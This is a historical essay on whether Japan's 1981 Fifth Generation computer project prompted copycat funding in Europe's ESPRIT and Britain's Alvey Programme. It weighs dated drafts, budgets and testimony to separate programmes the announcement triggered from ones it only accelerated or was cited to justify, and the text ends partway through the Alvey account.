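# Do rival governments' flagship programmes trigger copycat AI funding? The Fifth Generation case and today's AI announcements

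## Japan's Fifth Generation announcement and how to recognise a response to it

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at a conference in Tokyo. The ministry planned to spend ten years developing a new kind of computer that would reason from stored knowledge and converse with users in ordinary language. Within about two years Britain had the Alvey Programme, the European Community had ESPRIT and the United States had the Strategic Computing Initiative, each a large public programme of computing research. The usual account is that the West copied Japan after its announcement.

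Writers at the time described Western programmes as responses to Japan's project. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), Gaines wrote that the Japanese had "shocked a drowsy West" and that Western research had quickly turned to match theirs. Ray (1993), writing for a Japanese government institute, presented Alvey as a case study of a "European Response" to the project. The German computer scientist Bibel made the strongest claim in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), which listed Alvey, ESPRIT and several joint research centres as a "direct consequence" of what Japan had done.

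If the account is right, governments will soon fund their own programmes when a rival unveils a flagship programme (a large, named, public research or investment programme with a stated goal and period). This forecast would be useful now, because governments are unveiling AI programmes of this sort. But if Western funding was already coming in 1981, an observer could have inferred much less from the announcement.

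### What MITI announced

The plan came from a two-year study of the computers that the 1990s would need. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, began the study in 1979. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the study committee. MITI's electronics policy division organised it, and its members included people from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric. The Tokyo conference ran from 19 to 22 October 1981, and JIPDEC published the committee's findings in English that autumn as the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). Much of the report is about Japanese society. The committee hoped computers would raise productivity in farming, distribution and public services, save energy, and help the country cope with an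 ageing population.

Engineers counted computer generations by component: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then large-scale integrated circuits. JIPDEC's *第5世代のコンピュータ* ("The Fifth-Generation Computer"), a March 1982 summary of the plan, pointed out that the underlying design had hardly changed. A computer was still a machine for arithmetic that carried out one instruction after another. The planners wanted to replace that design and made two technical bets.

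One was logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine derives answers from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's parent, that Ken is Yumi's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent without step-by-step instructions. The project's core language would build on Prolog, an existing logic language. The other bet was parallel hardware, with about 1,000 processors working at once. The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, one inference being one step of a syllogism. They estimated that existing machines managed 10,000 to 100,000 and wanted 100 million to 1 billion, an improvement of at least a thousandfold. They also wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would get 90 per cent of the work right, leave the rest to a human, and cost no more than 30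 per cent as much as human translation.

Work began in April 1982, when the government set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described the arrangement in *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* (1985). Eight manufacturers supported the institute and, together with the telephone company NTT and a MITI laboratory, sent it 42 researchers. This was unusual for Japan, where companies in a joint project normally did the work in their own laboratories. The ten-year project had three phases: basic techniques, then subsystems, then complete prototypes.

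The Office gave a planned budget of $450 million for the first five years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the investment from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and counts that run to the project's end come to just under ¥57 billion. The dollar figures make spending look closer to the plan than it was, because the yen had risen sharply in between. Ishikawa converted at 130 yen to the dollar, whereas the Office used 231. If the Office applied that rate to the $450 million as well, the plan was for about ¥104 billion in five years, and Japan spent roughly half of that in ten, so planned annual spending was about four times actual annual spending. Headline figures, the totals that governments announce, deserve this kind of suspicion in general, since they may include private, old or conditional money.

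Writers also date the project differently. The Office of Technology Assessment dated its start to 1979, with the committee, and Gaines to April 1982, with ICOT. Ishikawa's figures stop in 1992, while Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, gave March 1995 as the completion date. The most important dates for the question of copying are October 1981, when the Tokyo conference was held, and April 1982, when ICOT opened, because some foreign proposals were made between them. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis on Alvey, recorded a workshop at Abingdon in January 1982 that produced a proposed British programme. Because that proposal predates ICOT's opening, it could be mistaken for an independent plan, but it came after the Tokyo conference, which a British delegation had attended.

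Some people in the West could have known of the Japanese plan before the October 1981 conference. The committee published its interim results in Japanese in June 1980, as JIPDEC's *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究中間成果報告*. Bibel recalled that Moto-oka and Kazuhiro Fuchi, later ICOT's director, came to Munich in September 1981 to brief him for the conference. A Western draft from the summer of 1981 probably owes nothing to the plan, but one would want to know what its authors had read and whom they had met. A draft from before June 1980 is much safer to treat as independent.

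### Why foreigners believed it

Japan's ten-year plan for reasoning machines was taken seriously because of the country behind it. Japanese firms had recently done very well in cars and semiconductors, and Gaines thought this record made Japan's high-technology planning credible. Otherwise the plan could easily have been ignored, because researchers had oversold artificial intelligence in the 1960s and, as Gaines noted, had suffered a backlash in the 1970s.

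The government had backed Japan's semiconductor industry. In 1976 MITI started a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting tens of thousands of components or more on a single chip. Seven companies formed a research association and worked with NTT and MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory; the government paid $150 million and industry $200 million. Their research was pre-competitive, meaning that rival companies shared it before any of them developed a product from it. By the later 1970s Japanese firms had 40 per cent of the world market for 16K memory chips, and in 1978 Fujitsu became the first company to announce commercial production of the next size up, the 64K chip, which stores about 64,000 bits.

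Our question depends on what ministers abroad believed about MITI, and the chip figures gave them good reason to believe that it could pick a technology, gather the companies and win Japan the market within a few years. The evidence for this was weaker than it looked. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* credits the VLSI project with the 64K chip, but adds that the project supported research the companies were already doing, and that success in the market is hard to trace to research alone. In 1980 the Japanese government paid for only 6.2 per cent of the country's research in information processing.

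Part of the alarm was about a separate MITI project, an eight-year supercomputer programme that began in January 1982. Its target was 10 billion arithmetic operations a second, and it directly threatened American makers such as Cray. Gaines complained that much of the press had lumped the two projects together. The Office of Technology Assessment did the same in 1985, when it described new supercomputers from Fujitsu and Hitachi as a major step in the fifth-generation effort. When a document of the period gives "the Fifth Generation" as a reason for spending, it is worth checking which Japanese project it refers to.

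### What an announcement can change

An announcement abroad can affect a programme at home in several ways, and the usual account does not distinguish between them. It can determine whether the programme exists at all, bring forward its start, raise its budget, or change what the money buys. It can also change only the speech in which a minister explains the programme.

In this report, an announcement triggers another government's programme if that programme would not have existed without it. It accelerates the programme if the programme would have come anyway, but later or smaller. Justification means that people cite a rival's programme in public to argue for money they already wanted for other reasons. In any of these cases, the content of the responding programme can also change, as when a ministry keeps its date and budget but moves money from chips to artificial intelligence.

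When a minister cites Japan in support of a funding programme, it is easy to mistake a justification for a trigger. Many people had a motive to cite Japan. Gaines wrote that Japan's credibility was "legitimating much related research in the West", and that the prestige and funding were welcome to many in the computing industry. Japan's planners had already used foreign programmes to help make the case for the Fifth Generation. In its March 1982 plan, JIPDEC observed that other countries were also subsidising computer research, and that Western countries were growing wary of sharing advanced technology, so Japan could no longer rely on catching up.

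One government can also appear to copy another when both are responding to a common cause. The early 1980s had at least two candidates, cheap chips and trade. Cheap chips made parallel machines conceivable everywhere, and the Japanese planners gave this as a reason for their own design. In trade, American imports of computers more than doubled between 1978 and 1981, from $755 million to $1.65 billion, and by 1982 Japan was the largest supplier. A government alarmed by those sales would have responded to Japan even without MITI's conference.

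### Five checks

We have to use indirect evidence to judge what would have happened without the announcement at the 1981 Tokyo conference. Five kinds of evidence are available for most of the cases below.

| Check | Trigger | Acceleration | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts from before the announcement | None, or only vague ones | A draft with a later start or a smaller sum | A draft close to the final programme |
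| Spending against the earlier trend | A new budget line from almost nothing | A clear rise above the trend | Growth along the trend |
| Likeness of content | Close, even in odd details | Partial | Closer to earlier work at home |
| Private testimony against public argument | The rival matters in both | In private, the rival is a reason to hurry | The rival matters mostly in public |
| The money when the rival's programme fades | It shrinks too | It falls back towards the trend | It carries on, perhaps under a new name |

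A pre-existing plan, meaning a proposal, draft, budget line or lobbying effort from before the announcement, is the best single piece of evidence that the announcement did not trigger the programme. But many ministry proposals never get any money, and historians mostly find the ones behind programmes that did. A draft proves that somebody wanted the programme, but not that a finance ministry would have paid for it without the announcement. The sum and start date in a draft therefore deserve as much attention as its existence.

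Spending figures show more directly what finance ministries did. The relevant evidence is funding added to existing budgets, as opposed to money that a department has moved or relabelled. But measuring a trend requires a consistent spending category, which computing in the early 1980s often lacked. The Office of Technology Assessment complained that American industrial statistics had no heading for information technology and that each country had its own way of counting. Totals can also overstate government spending. Japan's VLSI programme totalled $350 million, but the government paid less than half of that.

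Similar content is probably the weakest evidence that one programme was a response to another, though it is the most tempting to use. Alvey covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-machine interfaces. All four appear in the Japanese plan, but they would also have appeared in almost any list of promising fields that a computer scientist drew up in 1981. Japan could also have borrowed from Europe, where Prolog originated. Unusual choices shared by both programmes are better evidence. Few people outside Japan would have chosen to build a whole line of hardware around logic programming, so a rival programme that did so would be hard to explain without Japanese influence.

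The natural way to detect when a rival's programme was used as a justification is to compare what officials told each other in private with what ministers said in public, but evidence of the private discussions often comes from memory. Keliher interviewed 61 people in 1986 and 1987, some five years after the events, and placed Alvey's origins in "Swindon and Tokyo", Swindon being the home of Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. The testimony of Treleaven and Warren in the Fifth Generation project's own 1992 evaluation is later still and, though it may be right, comes from friends of the project. Treleaven, who had attended the Tokyo conference and worked briefly at ICOT, credited the project in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* with changing how Europe conducted its research. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren wrote that three Western research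 centres had come into being "largely following in the footsteps" of ICOT, just before urging Japan to keep ICOT's work going.

Recollections are also unreliable. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, reread an account of the project that he had written ten years earlier, found that he remembered none of it, and changed his presentation. The older account listed Japan's prestige among the project's aims, along with refuting the charge that the country only exploited imported knowledge. Official accounts of a project's purpose change over time too. Nakamura and Shibuya maintained in 1996 that industrial competitiveness had never been the goal, yet JIPDEC's 1981 report had included meeting international competition among its reasons and promised Japan "bargaining power". Documents from the time are better evidence than recollections, though even a confidential memo to a finance ministry is usually written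 to argue for money.

Finally, funding that existed only because of Japan should shrink once Japan's programme no longer looks like a threat. But a programme soon acquires staff, laboratories and grant-holders who will defend it whatever its origin, and governments cut programmes for many reasons unrelated to rivals. Sometimes the timing also prevents the comparison. Alvey's five-year term ended in June 1988, when the Japanese project still had nearly four of its planned ten years left.

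## Europe: the ESPRIT programme, 1979 to 1984

ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, paid companies, universities and laboratories from different European countries to do research together. People who knew the programme well disagreed about whether it was a response to Japan. Keliher, citing evidence to a House of Lords committee, said that ESPRIT pre-dated the Japanese project and was "in no way a response to it". But Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, wrote in the Fifth Generation project's own final evaluation that government delegations at the 1981 Tokyo conference concluded that Japan had a better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computers, and that the European Commission set up ESPRIT in response.

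The dates favour Keliher's account of the programme's origin, because the Commission was preparing something of this kind before October 1981. But the Commission had been proposing computing programmes since the mid-1970s, and governments had paid for very little of them, so we also need to explain why they paid for this one.

### The Commission's plans before Tokyo

The Commission, the European Community's executive, could propose a research programme, but only the Council, made up of member states' ministers, could approve it. In September 1983 Veronesi, an Italian member of the European Parliament, listed earlier European efforts to support computing in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy, Research and Technology* (1983). The list began with a Council resolution of July 1974, which called for a competitive European computer industry by the early 1980s. Commission proposals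 followed in 1975 and 1976. After ten years of such efforts, Veronesi thought it "questionable" to call ESPRIT a first programme.

Little had come of these plans because the larger governments preferred to support their own firms. *High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992), a history of ESPRIT's origins, describes the 1970s as the high point of "national champions", favoured domestic companies such as ICL in Britain and CII in France. As long as ministers thought this policy might work, they had no reason to pool money in Brussels.

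The work that led to ESPRIT began in 1978, when the Commission set up a forecasting group called FAST. The group concluded that no European country could cover the whole range of information technologies alone. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, backed a few officials in the group who worked on computing and later gave them their own task force. In September 1979 he proposed that industry, governments and the Community draw up a common strategy. The Commission sent its version to the heads of government who met in Dublin that November. Its six goals were common technical standards, basic research on chips, European data banks, a network linking public bodies, a joint position in world space and telecommunications organisations, and less public resistance to innovation; artificial intelligence was not among them.

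The Commission then worked on two things at once. One was a programme for equipment and software for designing and making chips. The Council had asked for action on microelectronics in a resolution of 11 September 1979, according to *Community actions (EEC) in the field of microelectronic technology, 1982-1985*, an entry in CORDIS, the Community's research database. In July 1980 the Commission asked for 100 million units of account over four years. Ministers were still haggling over it when the Tokyo conference met. On 23 October 1981, the day after the conference closed, the British government told the House of Commons that it was time "for the talking to stop and for action to start", according to Hansard (1981), the official record of debates. The research ministers approved the programme in November, but for only 40 million.

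The other was a study of Europe's long-term research needs in information technology, which Roland Hüber of the FAST group started in 1980. The Battelle Memorial Institute and other consultants worked on the study, which took about eighteen months and led to a planning exercise for ESPRIT.

Davignon also tried to win over the companies. In February 1980 he met senior people from Europe's ten largest computer and telecommunications manufacturers. They liked the idea of a European strategy, and some told him that the Commission was underestimating what Japanese development work would do to European markets by 1990. At a briefing for executives that July, he said that Japan had caught up with the United States in chips in only four years, while its government spent less than Europe's governments combined. He wanted to double Europe's share of world chip production, from 6 to 12 per cent, by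 1985.

Well over a year before the Tokyo conference, the discussion already reflected fear of Japan, and the Commission had a strategy, a study under way, a chip proposal before ministers and the beginnings of an alliance with industry. It did not yet have a costed plan for a large joint research programme.

### The Round Table and the pilot projects

In late 1981 Davignon invited the heads of twelve companies to what became known as the Round Table. The companies were AEG, Nixdorf and Siemens from Germany, Bull, CGE and Thomson from France, GEC, ICL and Plessey from Britain, Olivetti and STET from Italy, and Philips from the Netherlands. Davignon told them that any company that stayed on its own would end up subordinate to the Americans and the Japanese, and that national programmes would keep duplicating each other's work. If they wanted to work together, he would find the money. The heads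 agreed with his analysis but would not commit immediately.

The companies changed their minds and backed the idea after talking among themselves. At a second meeting, Davignon asked them to propose a programme, and they formed a steering committee. The committee and Commission officials chose five fields: advanced microelectronics, advanced computing, software, office automation and computer systems for factories. By the spring of 1982, panels of company engineers were working out the details. One executive told Sandholtz about a day when each company took a room in his offices and people went round in pairs looking for projects they could share. By evening they had a list, which led to the pilot projects.

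On 25 May 1982 the Commission made its first formal submission, a fourteen-page paper called *Towards a European strategic programme for research and development in information technologies*. Ministers welcomed it in June, and in August the Commission asked for a one-year pilot phase with sixteen projects. The largest, at 3.1 million ECU, was a common set of tools for writing software. (The ECU was the Community's accounting currency, worth a little under a dollar in 1983.) The Council approved the pilot phase on 21 December 1982 with 11.5 million ECU of Community money, which the participants had to match. The Commission received more than 200 proposals and could fund 38. About 70 per cent of the money went to the twelve companies that had planned the programme.

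### The fight over the main programme

On 2 June 1983 the Commission proposed the main programme, which would cost 1.5 billion ECU over five years and form the first part of a ten-year plan. The Community would pay half and the participants the other half. Governments argued about the money for nearly nine months, though none opposed the research itself.

France caused the first upset at the Council of 26 October 1983, when Jean Auroux, the energy minister, who was standing in for a colleague, rejected the Community's proposed share of 750 million ECU and suggested a ceiling of 400 million. This puzzled the other delegations, since France had circulated a paper calling for more European cooperation only a month before. According to Sandholtz, the officials who briefed Auroux had not kept up with their government's change of policy. France dropped its objections on 5 November, and the ministers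 settled on 700 million.

West Germany and Britain still held back because they wanted Community finances reformed first. On 13 December the ministers agreed on how to manage ESPRIT but did not decide how to finance it, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1983). Davignon made his case to Margaret Thatcher in London and also in Bonn. The Germans eventually accepted a compromise that capped the Community's total research spending at 600 million ECU a year for two years, with ESPRIT among the programmes with first call on the money. The Council approved ESPRIT on 28 February 1984 and restored the Community's share to the full 750 million ECU.

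Only part of ESPRIT's budget was new money. Under the compromise, the Commission had promised to run the programme within existing research appropriations in 1984 and 1985, so part of its early funding came at the expense of other projects. The smaller member states complained about this because they benefited more from those projects. The headline figure of 1.5 billion ECU also included the half paid by companies, which would presumably have funded some of that research anyway.

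### Did ESPRIT come first?

Keliher's claim that ESPRIT pre-dated the Japanese project depends on what one compares. Japan was ahead at each of three corresponding stages. JIPDEC began its study in 1979, and Hüber began his in 1980. Japan presented its plan in October 1981, and the Commission presented ESPRIT in May 1982. ICOT opened in April 1982, and ESPRIT's pilot projects started in 1983.

The announcement did not trigger ESPRIT, because the Commission's work began earlier. Someone in Brussels could conceivably have heard of JIPDEC's interim results of June 1980 while the long-term study was taking shape, but that would not explain Davignon's proposal of September 1979 or a forecasting group that dated from 1978.

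Treleaven's version is therefore wrong about where ESPRIT came from. His mistake is understandable, since the first public paper on ESPRIT appeared seven months after a conference he had attended. The Commission's earlier work was also deliberately hidden. Sandholtz found that the studies it had paid for "had to vanish" because the twelve companies needed to present ESPRIT to their governments as their own idea. Anyone following events from a university would have seen the Tokyo conference, followed by sudden enthusiasm from industry and then a programme.

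Sandholtz is not entirely consistent on this point. He writes that the Fifth Generation project "provoked a series of imitator programs in Europe", but goes on to describe only Britain's Alvey Programme as a reaction to it. He explains ESPRIT by the failure of national policies, the companies' need for partners, and Davignon.

Treleaven also claimed that Europe learned from Japan how to organise research. Before the Tokyo conference, he wrote, European companies had little to do with universities, and almost nothing to do with companies or universities in other European countries. Afterwards, joint pre-competitive research became the normal way for governments to fund the field. Sandholtz's interviews partly support this. An early member of Davignon's task force told him that they had the Japanese model in mind.

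However, the model they had in mind was older than the Fifth Generation. It was the way Japan had organised its earlier computer projects and the VLSI chip project of 1976. Davignon was presumably thinking of these in July 1980 when he spoke of Japan catching up in four years. The Fifth Generation project was a poor match for ESPRIT, because ICOT brought researchers from different companies together in one institute, while ESPRIT paid consortia of existing organisations. The Commission did imitate Japan, but it imitated a method that already seemed to have worked, whereas the Fifth Generation was still only a plan in October 1981.

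### Fear of Japan and fear of America

Japanese sales were also alarming enough by themselves, so a mention of Japan in the ESPRIT papers is not necessarily a reference to the Fifth Generation. Japanese firms had 12 per cent of the world market for 4K memory chips in the mid-1970s and 70 per cent of the market for 64K chips in 1981. Siemens was building its largest mainframes under licence from Fujitsu, and ICL sold a Fujitsu machine as its own. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), a thesis on British policy towards ESPRIT, reports that Europe had a trade surplus in information technology in 1975 and a deficit of about $9 billion by 1983.

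American companies also did much of the damage. Thirteen of the 25 largest computer companies operating in Europe in 1983 were American, and together they had 81 per cent of the market. IBM alone had more revenue than the next nine companies combined. Japanese firms still had less than a tenth of the European chip market in 1980, although their share was growing. The Commission nearly always named Japan and the United States together in its papers. Michel Carpentier, the French official in charge of ESPRIT, argued in the article *Technologies de l'information* that the programme could not close the gap with the two countries by itself, but that Europe had very little chance of catching up without it.

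The two programmes also had a common cause, because research was becoming too expensive for single firms. A one-kilobit memory chip had cost about $2 million to develop, and a one-megabit chip cost around $100 million. European firms responded by looking for partners, making 15 cooperation agreements in computing, chips and telecommunications in 1980, 31 in 1981 and 58 in 1982. The rise had therefore begun before anyone could have reacted to Japan's programme. Most of the firms' partners were then American, and Davignon offered them European partners and funding for half the cost of the research.

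### What the announcement may still have changed

None of this rules out acceleration, and the Council's treatment of three Commission proposals gives a rough test of it.

| Programme | Proposed | Approved | Time taken | Community money requested | Community money approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | July 1980 | November 1981 | 16 months | 100 million over four years | 40 million |
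| ESPRIT pilot phase | August 1982 | December 1982 | 4 months | 11.5 million ECU | 11.5 million ECU |
| ESPRIT main phase | June 1983 | February 1984 | 9 months | 750 million ECU over five years | 750 million ECU |

The Council was quicker and more generous after 1981, as one would expect if the announcement had frightened ministers. But they made their deepest cut in November 1981, only a few weeks after the conference, when any fear should have been strongest. The pilot phase was also easy to approve, because it was cheap and the Commission had promised that it committed nobody to anything further.

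The companies' lobbying explains the change better. Sandholtz interviewed officials and executives in Paris, London and Bonn, and they agreed that the twelve firms had done much to persuade their governments. An official in the French research ministry told him that when the country's three largest electronics firms all call something a good idea, "the officials listen". In a joint letter to Davignon, the companies warned that without a large enough cooperative programme "most if not all of the current IT industry could disappear" within a few years. France changed its mind in 1983 partly because its government had discovered that it could not afford its own national electronics plan.

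The Fifth Generation announcement could have influenced ESPRIT through the companies. When Davignon addressed the Round Table, he pointed to the major new programmes in Japan and the United States. A Community official said in late 1981 that the Fifth Generation was an acute challenge to European firms, many of which stayed profitable only through technical links with Japanese companies. So people in Brussels were using the announcement as an argument almost immediately. It is harder to tell whether it also made Davignon call the meeting, because Sandholtz dates the invitation only to "late 1981", which could be just before or just after the Tokyo conference.

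The growth in size is more striking than the gain in speed. In 1980 the Commission wanted 25 million a year for microelectronics, and in 1983 it wanted 150 million a year for ESPRIT, partly because ESPRIT covered five fields instead of one. The first sum Sandholtz mentions for ESPRIT, 10 to 12 million ECU for the pilot projects, dates from the spring of 1982. Davignon may have had a large programme in mind in 1980, but nobody had set a budget for it, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the final one. This is the weakest part of the case for independence.

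The Commission's stated reasons for ESPRIT's size had little to do with the Fifth Generation. It estimated that industry in the United States and Japan put 5 to 10 per cent of its research spending into long-term, pre-competitive work. European industry spent about $5 billion a year on research in the field, and ESPRIT would raise the long-term share to 6 per cent. Matching the Japanese project would have cost far less. By Sandholtz's figures, Japan spent $33.7 million of a planned $40 million on the Fifth Generation in its first three years.

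The papers that went to ministers and members of parliament contain little about the Fifth Generation project. When the Commission proposed the pilot phase, it mentioned the "Japanese fifth generation computer concept" in the section on office automation, after complaining that IBM and Xerox each spent more on the subject than all of European industry and academia. The draft Council decision of 1983 had two basic justifications, the common market and the importance of research, and Japan appears in neither. The omission means little, since a Community decision had to rest on the aims of the treaties. Veronesi, however, wrote of a race to build a "fifth generation computer", but he described a high-speed machine that six Japanese firms were developing. That sounds more like MITI's separate supercomputer programme than like ICOT, which had eight manufacturers behind it.

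The announcement's most probable influence was on ESPRIT's content. The Commission's plans of 1979 and 1980 were about chips, standards and networks. By 1984 ESPRIT had a field called advanced information processing, which was to prepare industry for the move from data processing to "knowledge processing systems". CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* describes these as the key to "the next computer generation", vocabulary very close to Japan's. The field was a substantial part of the programme, with 1,695 of the work plan's roughly 7,200 man-years, slightly more than microelectronics.

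The Commission had also thought less about advanced information processing. In the 1982 proposal, its goals for that area were vaguer than those for microelectronics, which were the most specific, down to the width of features on a chip. Britain's Alvey planners were able to reuse ESPRIT's draft chip programme. One would expect this if the Commission had been working on chips since 1978 and had taken up reasoning machines more recently.

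That suggests Japanese influence but does not prove it. The twelve companies could well have included artificial intelligence anyway, and ESPRIT did not adopt Japan's reliance on logic programming. A draft of Hüber's study from before October 1981 would be the best evidence either way. If it already had a large section on knowledge processing, very little in ESPRIT could be credited to Japan.

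## Britain: the Alvey Programme, 1981 to 1983

The Alvey Programme paid British companies, universities and government laboratories to do computing research together. It took its name from John Alvey, director of technology at British Telecom, who chaired the committee that designed it. The government approved it in April 1983, eighteen months after the Tokyo conference. AIM25's *Alvey Programme*, the catalogue entry for the programme's papers at the University of London, describes the programme as "a direct response" to Japan's announcement.

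The usual account fits Britain better than it fits ESPRIT. Six British delegates went to Tokyo, came home alarmed, and helped write a costed proposal within three months. But many of its backers already wanted money for computing research, and when ministers finally agreed to the programme, they told Parliament it would not raise planned spending.

### Who wanted a programme before the conference

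Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government took office in 1979 intending to stop subsidising industry. Keith Joseph, the industry secretary, brought copies of *The Wealth of Nations* for his officials to read. The officials had budgets to protect, and Reay Atkinson, who ran the Department of Industry's information technology division, wrote a paper called "A Strategy for Information Technology", which recommended that the government support the industry by buying from it and subsidising its research. According to Ringrose, the minister who received the paper bellowed, "We don't have strategies in this government."

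Others soon made similar proposals. In June 1980 Kenneth Baker, a Conservative backbencher who advised the software company Logica, called for a minister for information technology and a large research programme. The government's advisory council on applied research recommended much the same in September. Thatcher created the ministerial post that autumn, and Baker took it over in January 1981. In a written answer that July, she acknowledged "the central role that the Government must play" in promoting the technology (Hansard, 1981). Joseph also promised £80 million for research in the field. He left the department in September 1981, so the promise must predate the Tokyo conference.

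Researchers were lobbying too. In August 1981 Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College asked the Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research, for a special programme in "intelligent knowledge-based systems", British researchers' term for artificial intelligence at the time. They met Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired the council's information engineering committee. They lobbied before the conference, but Japan's plans may still have influenced them. JIPDEC had published its interim results fourteen months earlier, and Kowalski, as a founder of logic programming, was more likely than most to know what the Japanese were planning.

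The following month, Clarke's committee learned that it would probably lose money. Every year the research council's engineering board forecast its spending for the next five years. The chairmen of its subject committees argued for their own fields, and the independent members decided between them. In September 1981 they thought that microelectronics had done well enough lately, and the forecast showed a 25 per cent fall in the council's money for it, as Keliher found. (Ringrose wrote that the fall was in knowledge-based systems.)

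Clarke and David Thomas, of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, decided to fight the cut. They thought their best chance was to propose a national programme so large that the council would need much more money. Thomas had said at a press seminar earlier in 1981 that success in information technology might require cooperative programmes "involving massive numbers of staff". Keliher adds that the two men had something like ESPRIT in mind. If so, they knew of the plan before the Commission presented it the following May, perhaps because Clarke's employer was one of the companies that Davignon was courting.

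By the time the delegation left for Tokyo, Britain had a minister who wanted a research programme, officials who had proposed research subsidies, and scientists who were looking for a way to reverse a cut. Nobody had yet written down what a national programme would contain or cost.

### The delegation and the Abingdon workshop

MITI's invitation reached the Department of Industry in September 1981. Atkinson led the delegation, accompanied by Charles Read of the Inter-Bank Research Organisation, Alan Fox of the defence ministry's radar laboratory, and professors Brian Randell of Newcastle, Roger Needham of Cambridge and Mike Rogers of Bristol.

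Baker had hoped the trip would lead to joint ventures between British and Japanese firms. Ringrose reports that MITI's officials had no interest in joint ventures but were keen to recruit British academics for their own project. The delegates feared a brain drain. They came home "deeply shaken", Atkinson told her, and convinced that nobody would want British firms as partners until Britain had its own programme.

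Clarke's committee was still short of money. The research council told him he could have more if it came from the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised on how to divide the science budget. For that he would need a national initiative, and in November he wrote to Atkinson suggesting that the department hold a workshop to plan one. That month Thomas and Brian Oakley, the research council's secretary, visited Atkinson to ask for a place at the delegation's briefing for industry. Atkinson admitted that his department did not have the resources for Clarke's workshop, and Oakley quickly offered to host it.

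Keliher and Ringrose disagree about when Clarke first approached the department. Keliher dates Clarke's letter to November, after the conference. Ringrose wrote that Clarke had urged the department to start a fifth-generation programme before the delegation left, citing *Alvey: Britain's Strategic Computing Initiative*, a history by Oakley and Kenneth Owen. Both could be right if Clarke raised the idea in conversation in September and put it in writing two months later. Keliher's date is better documented, because he also describes Atkinson's reply and the meeting with Oakley, and he interviewed the participants about five years before Ringrose did. An earlier approach would show only that Clarke wanted a programme before the Tokyo conference, which his fight over the cut already suggests, not that the department was ready to pay for one.

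The workshop began on 4 January 1982 at Coseners House in Abingdon, and snow kept everyone there for its four days. Clarke chaired it, and all six members of the Tokyo delegation attended, along with officials from the research council and the industry and defence ministries. The participants proposed a programme with a "single focus", knowledge-based systems, at a preliminary cost of £250 million over five years. The money would be "over and above that already committed by government and industry", and the government would pay the full cost of long-range research. They also thought Britain should organise its own researchers before it considered working with the European Community or Japan.

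At the end of January, the delegates and the workshop's organisers presented all this to the heads of Britain's computing companies at a London hotel. Baker opened the meeting by saying he was delighted that no press were there, because the companies needed to be frank. The companies agreed that Britain needed a programme, but they did not want this one, which officials and academics had drawn up without them, and asked for an inquiry instead. Over lunch, executives from GEC and Ferranti, and perhaps Plessey, suggested to a senior civil servant that Alvey should lead it. Several of them knew Alvey from his years buying equipment for the defence ministry.

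### The committee and its backers

The government announced Alvey's committee on 6 April 1982. Alvey was surprised to find that Baker and two officials had already chosen the other members, six industrialists and four civil servants. After the first meeting, the committee added one academic, Needham. At that meeting an industrialist asked the defence ministry's representative, "What the hell are you doing here?" because the programme was supposed to be for industry.

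The ministry was there to save money. It had been considering its own chip programme, Very High Performance Integrated Circuits, and normally paid companies the full cost of such research. Under the committee's plan, it could support similar work at half the cost. Keliher suspected that this explained the industrialist's outburst, since his company stood to lose a generous contract.

The research council wanted to keep up its work in fields where its own forecast showed a cut. The Department of Industry had the most to gain. Its ministers disliked subsidies, and two recent ones had embarrassed them: a second payment of £25 million to the chip maker Inmos, and a £200 million credit guarantee for the computer company ICL. Its officials needed a form of support that Conservatives could accept. If the government paid only for basic research in universities, the education department would get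 the money, so the officials argued that the government should pay half the cost of long-term research that companies did together. Robert Telford of GEC-Marconi, who later chaired the programme's steering committee, told Ringrose that they were looking for "something to get hold of and do".

Ringrose was testing a theory that officials compete for budgets and responsibilities, so she was likely to notice such motives. Her chronology also has a problem, because she says the officials devised this argument after the Tokyo conference to win over Joseph, who had by then moved to the education department. Either they had worked out some of it before the conference, or the minister they had to convince was Joseph's successor, Patrick Jenkin, who was much more willing to help industry. If they had worked out some of it earlier, the half-funded research scheme predates the British response to Japan.

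Motives like these also affected the size of the programme. Ringrose found that Alvey originally had about £100 million in mind and that officials from the Department of Industry suggested he triple it. The officials were mostly defending a figure that their colleagues had agreed in January, when the Abingdon workshop proposed £250 million of public money. The committee's final figure of £350 million included a contribution from industry, and the committee wanted the government to pay roughly two-thirds. One civil servant remarked to Keliher that two-thirds of £350 million was "near enough" to £250 million.

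Someone may have chosen that figure to match Japan's. Keliher puts the cost of the Japanese plan at about £700 million over ten years, the same annual rate as £350 million over five. But neither he nor Ringrose reports that anyone tried to match it, and the Abingdon total was the sum of ten separate estimates. Because the numbers are round, the match could fairly easily be a coincidence.

### Eight months in Whitehall

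Alvey's committee worked quickly because Baker wanted the report by the summer and an election was approaching. He received it in September 1982. Ministers then took until the end of April 1983 to decide.

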